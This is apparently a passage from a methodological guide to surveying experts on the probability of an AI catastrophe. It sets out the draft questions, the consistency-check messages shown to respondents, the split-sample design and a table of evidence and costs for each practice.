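2. What are the lowest and highest probabilities that you would consider reasonable for this event? Lowest ___ per cent, highest ___ per cent
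3. What were your main reasons for your answer to question 1? If you compared AI with any past events or developments, please name them.
4. Suppose that an AI catastrophe does happen. How likely is it to take each form? Extinction ___ per cent, collapse ___ per cent, disempowerment ___ per cent (total 100)

*Several questions on other subjects come here. The definition of an AI catastrophe then appears again.*

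5. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. What is the probability that it will exist by 31 December 2100? ___ per cent
6. If it does exist by then, what is the probability of an AI catastrophe? ___ per cent
7. If it does not exist by then, what is the probability of an AI catastrophe? ___ per cent
8. Before today, how much had you thought about whether AI could cause a catastrophe? Not at all / A little / A moderate amount / A lot
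9. Which published estimates of this risk, if any, do you remember seeing?

Three messages appear when they apply:

- After question 1: "You entered 0.2 per cent. This means 2 in 1,000, or 1 in 500. Is that what you meant?" The respondent can confirm or change the answer.
- After an answer of 0 or 50 to question 1: For 0, "Do you mean that this is impossible, or that its probability is too small to estimate?" For 50, "Do you mean that this is about as likely to happen as not, or that you are unsure of the chances?"
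- After question 7: "Your answers to questions 5, 6 and 7 imply that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 8.1 per cent. Your answer to question 1 was 2 per cent. You can change any of these answers or leave them as they are."

The figures in the last message are for a respondent who answered 80, 10 and 0.5 per cent to questions 5, 6 and 7. The headline result uses the answers to question 1 as they stood before respondents saw question 5, including any corrections made after the first message.

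To compare the results with earlier surveys, a random half of the sample can answer ESPAI's general question, in its published wording, before seeing the definition. The difference between their answers to that question and the other half's answers to question 1 measures the combined effect of the deadline and the more precise definition. The headline result then uses only the half who started with question 1, since the ESPAI question may influence later answers.

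### Evidence and cost

Nobody has tested this protocol as a whole, so following it doesn't make a survey valid. In the table, a practice counts as tested if somebody has tried it and reported what it changed or revealed. The costs are rough estimates.

| Practice | Evidence | Time | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the construct | Untested | 1 week | 5 outside readers |
| 2. Draft the questions | Untested | 2 weeks | None |
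| 3. Think-aloud interviews | Tested on experts judging AI catastrophe; they reveal faults, but their effect on the final figures is unknown | 2 weeks | 12, for an hour each |
| 4. Pilot | Tested only elsewhere, on risks from AI persuasion | 2 weeks | 60 |
| 5. Random versions | Tested on experts judging AI catastrophe | No extra time per person | About 1,070 per version for a 6-point difference |
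| 6a. Ask for a range | Tested only elsewhere, on quantities that people could later check | 1 minute per person | No extra people |
| 6b. Ask for reasons | Untested for its effect on the answers | 2 minutes per person | A third of the sample is enough |
| 7. Show incoherent answers | Untested | 2 days of programming, and 1 minute per person affected | No extra people |
| 8. Repeat the question | Tested only elsewhere, on LEAP's forecasts of AI's importance | 6 weeks' wait, then 5 minutes per person | 200 of the original sample |
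| 9. Publish everything | Tested only elsewhere, on the reanalysis of ESPAI's timing forecasts | 1 week | None |

With a month to collect the main answers, the whole process takes four to five months. A designer who can't do all of it should drop the second version rather than the interviews. Dropping that version reduces the number of respondents needed by more than 1,000 and saves about $53,500 in payments, while twelve interviews take twelve hours of experts' time. If the interviews show that people misunderstand the question, a larger sample would make the results more precise but wouldn't correct the misunderstanding.
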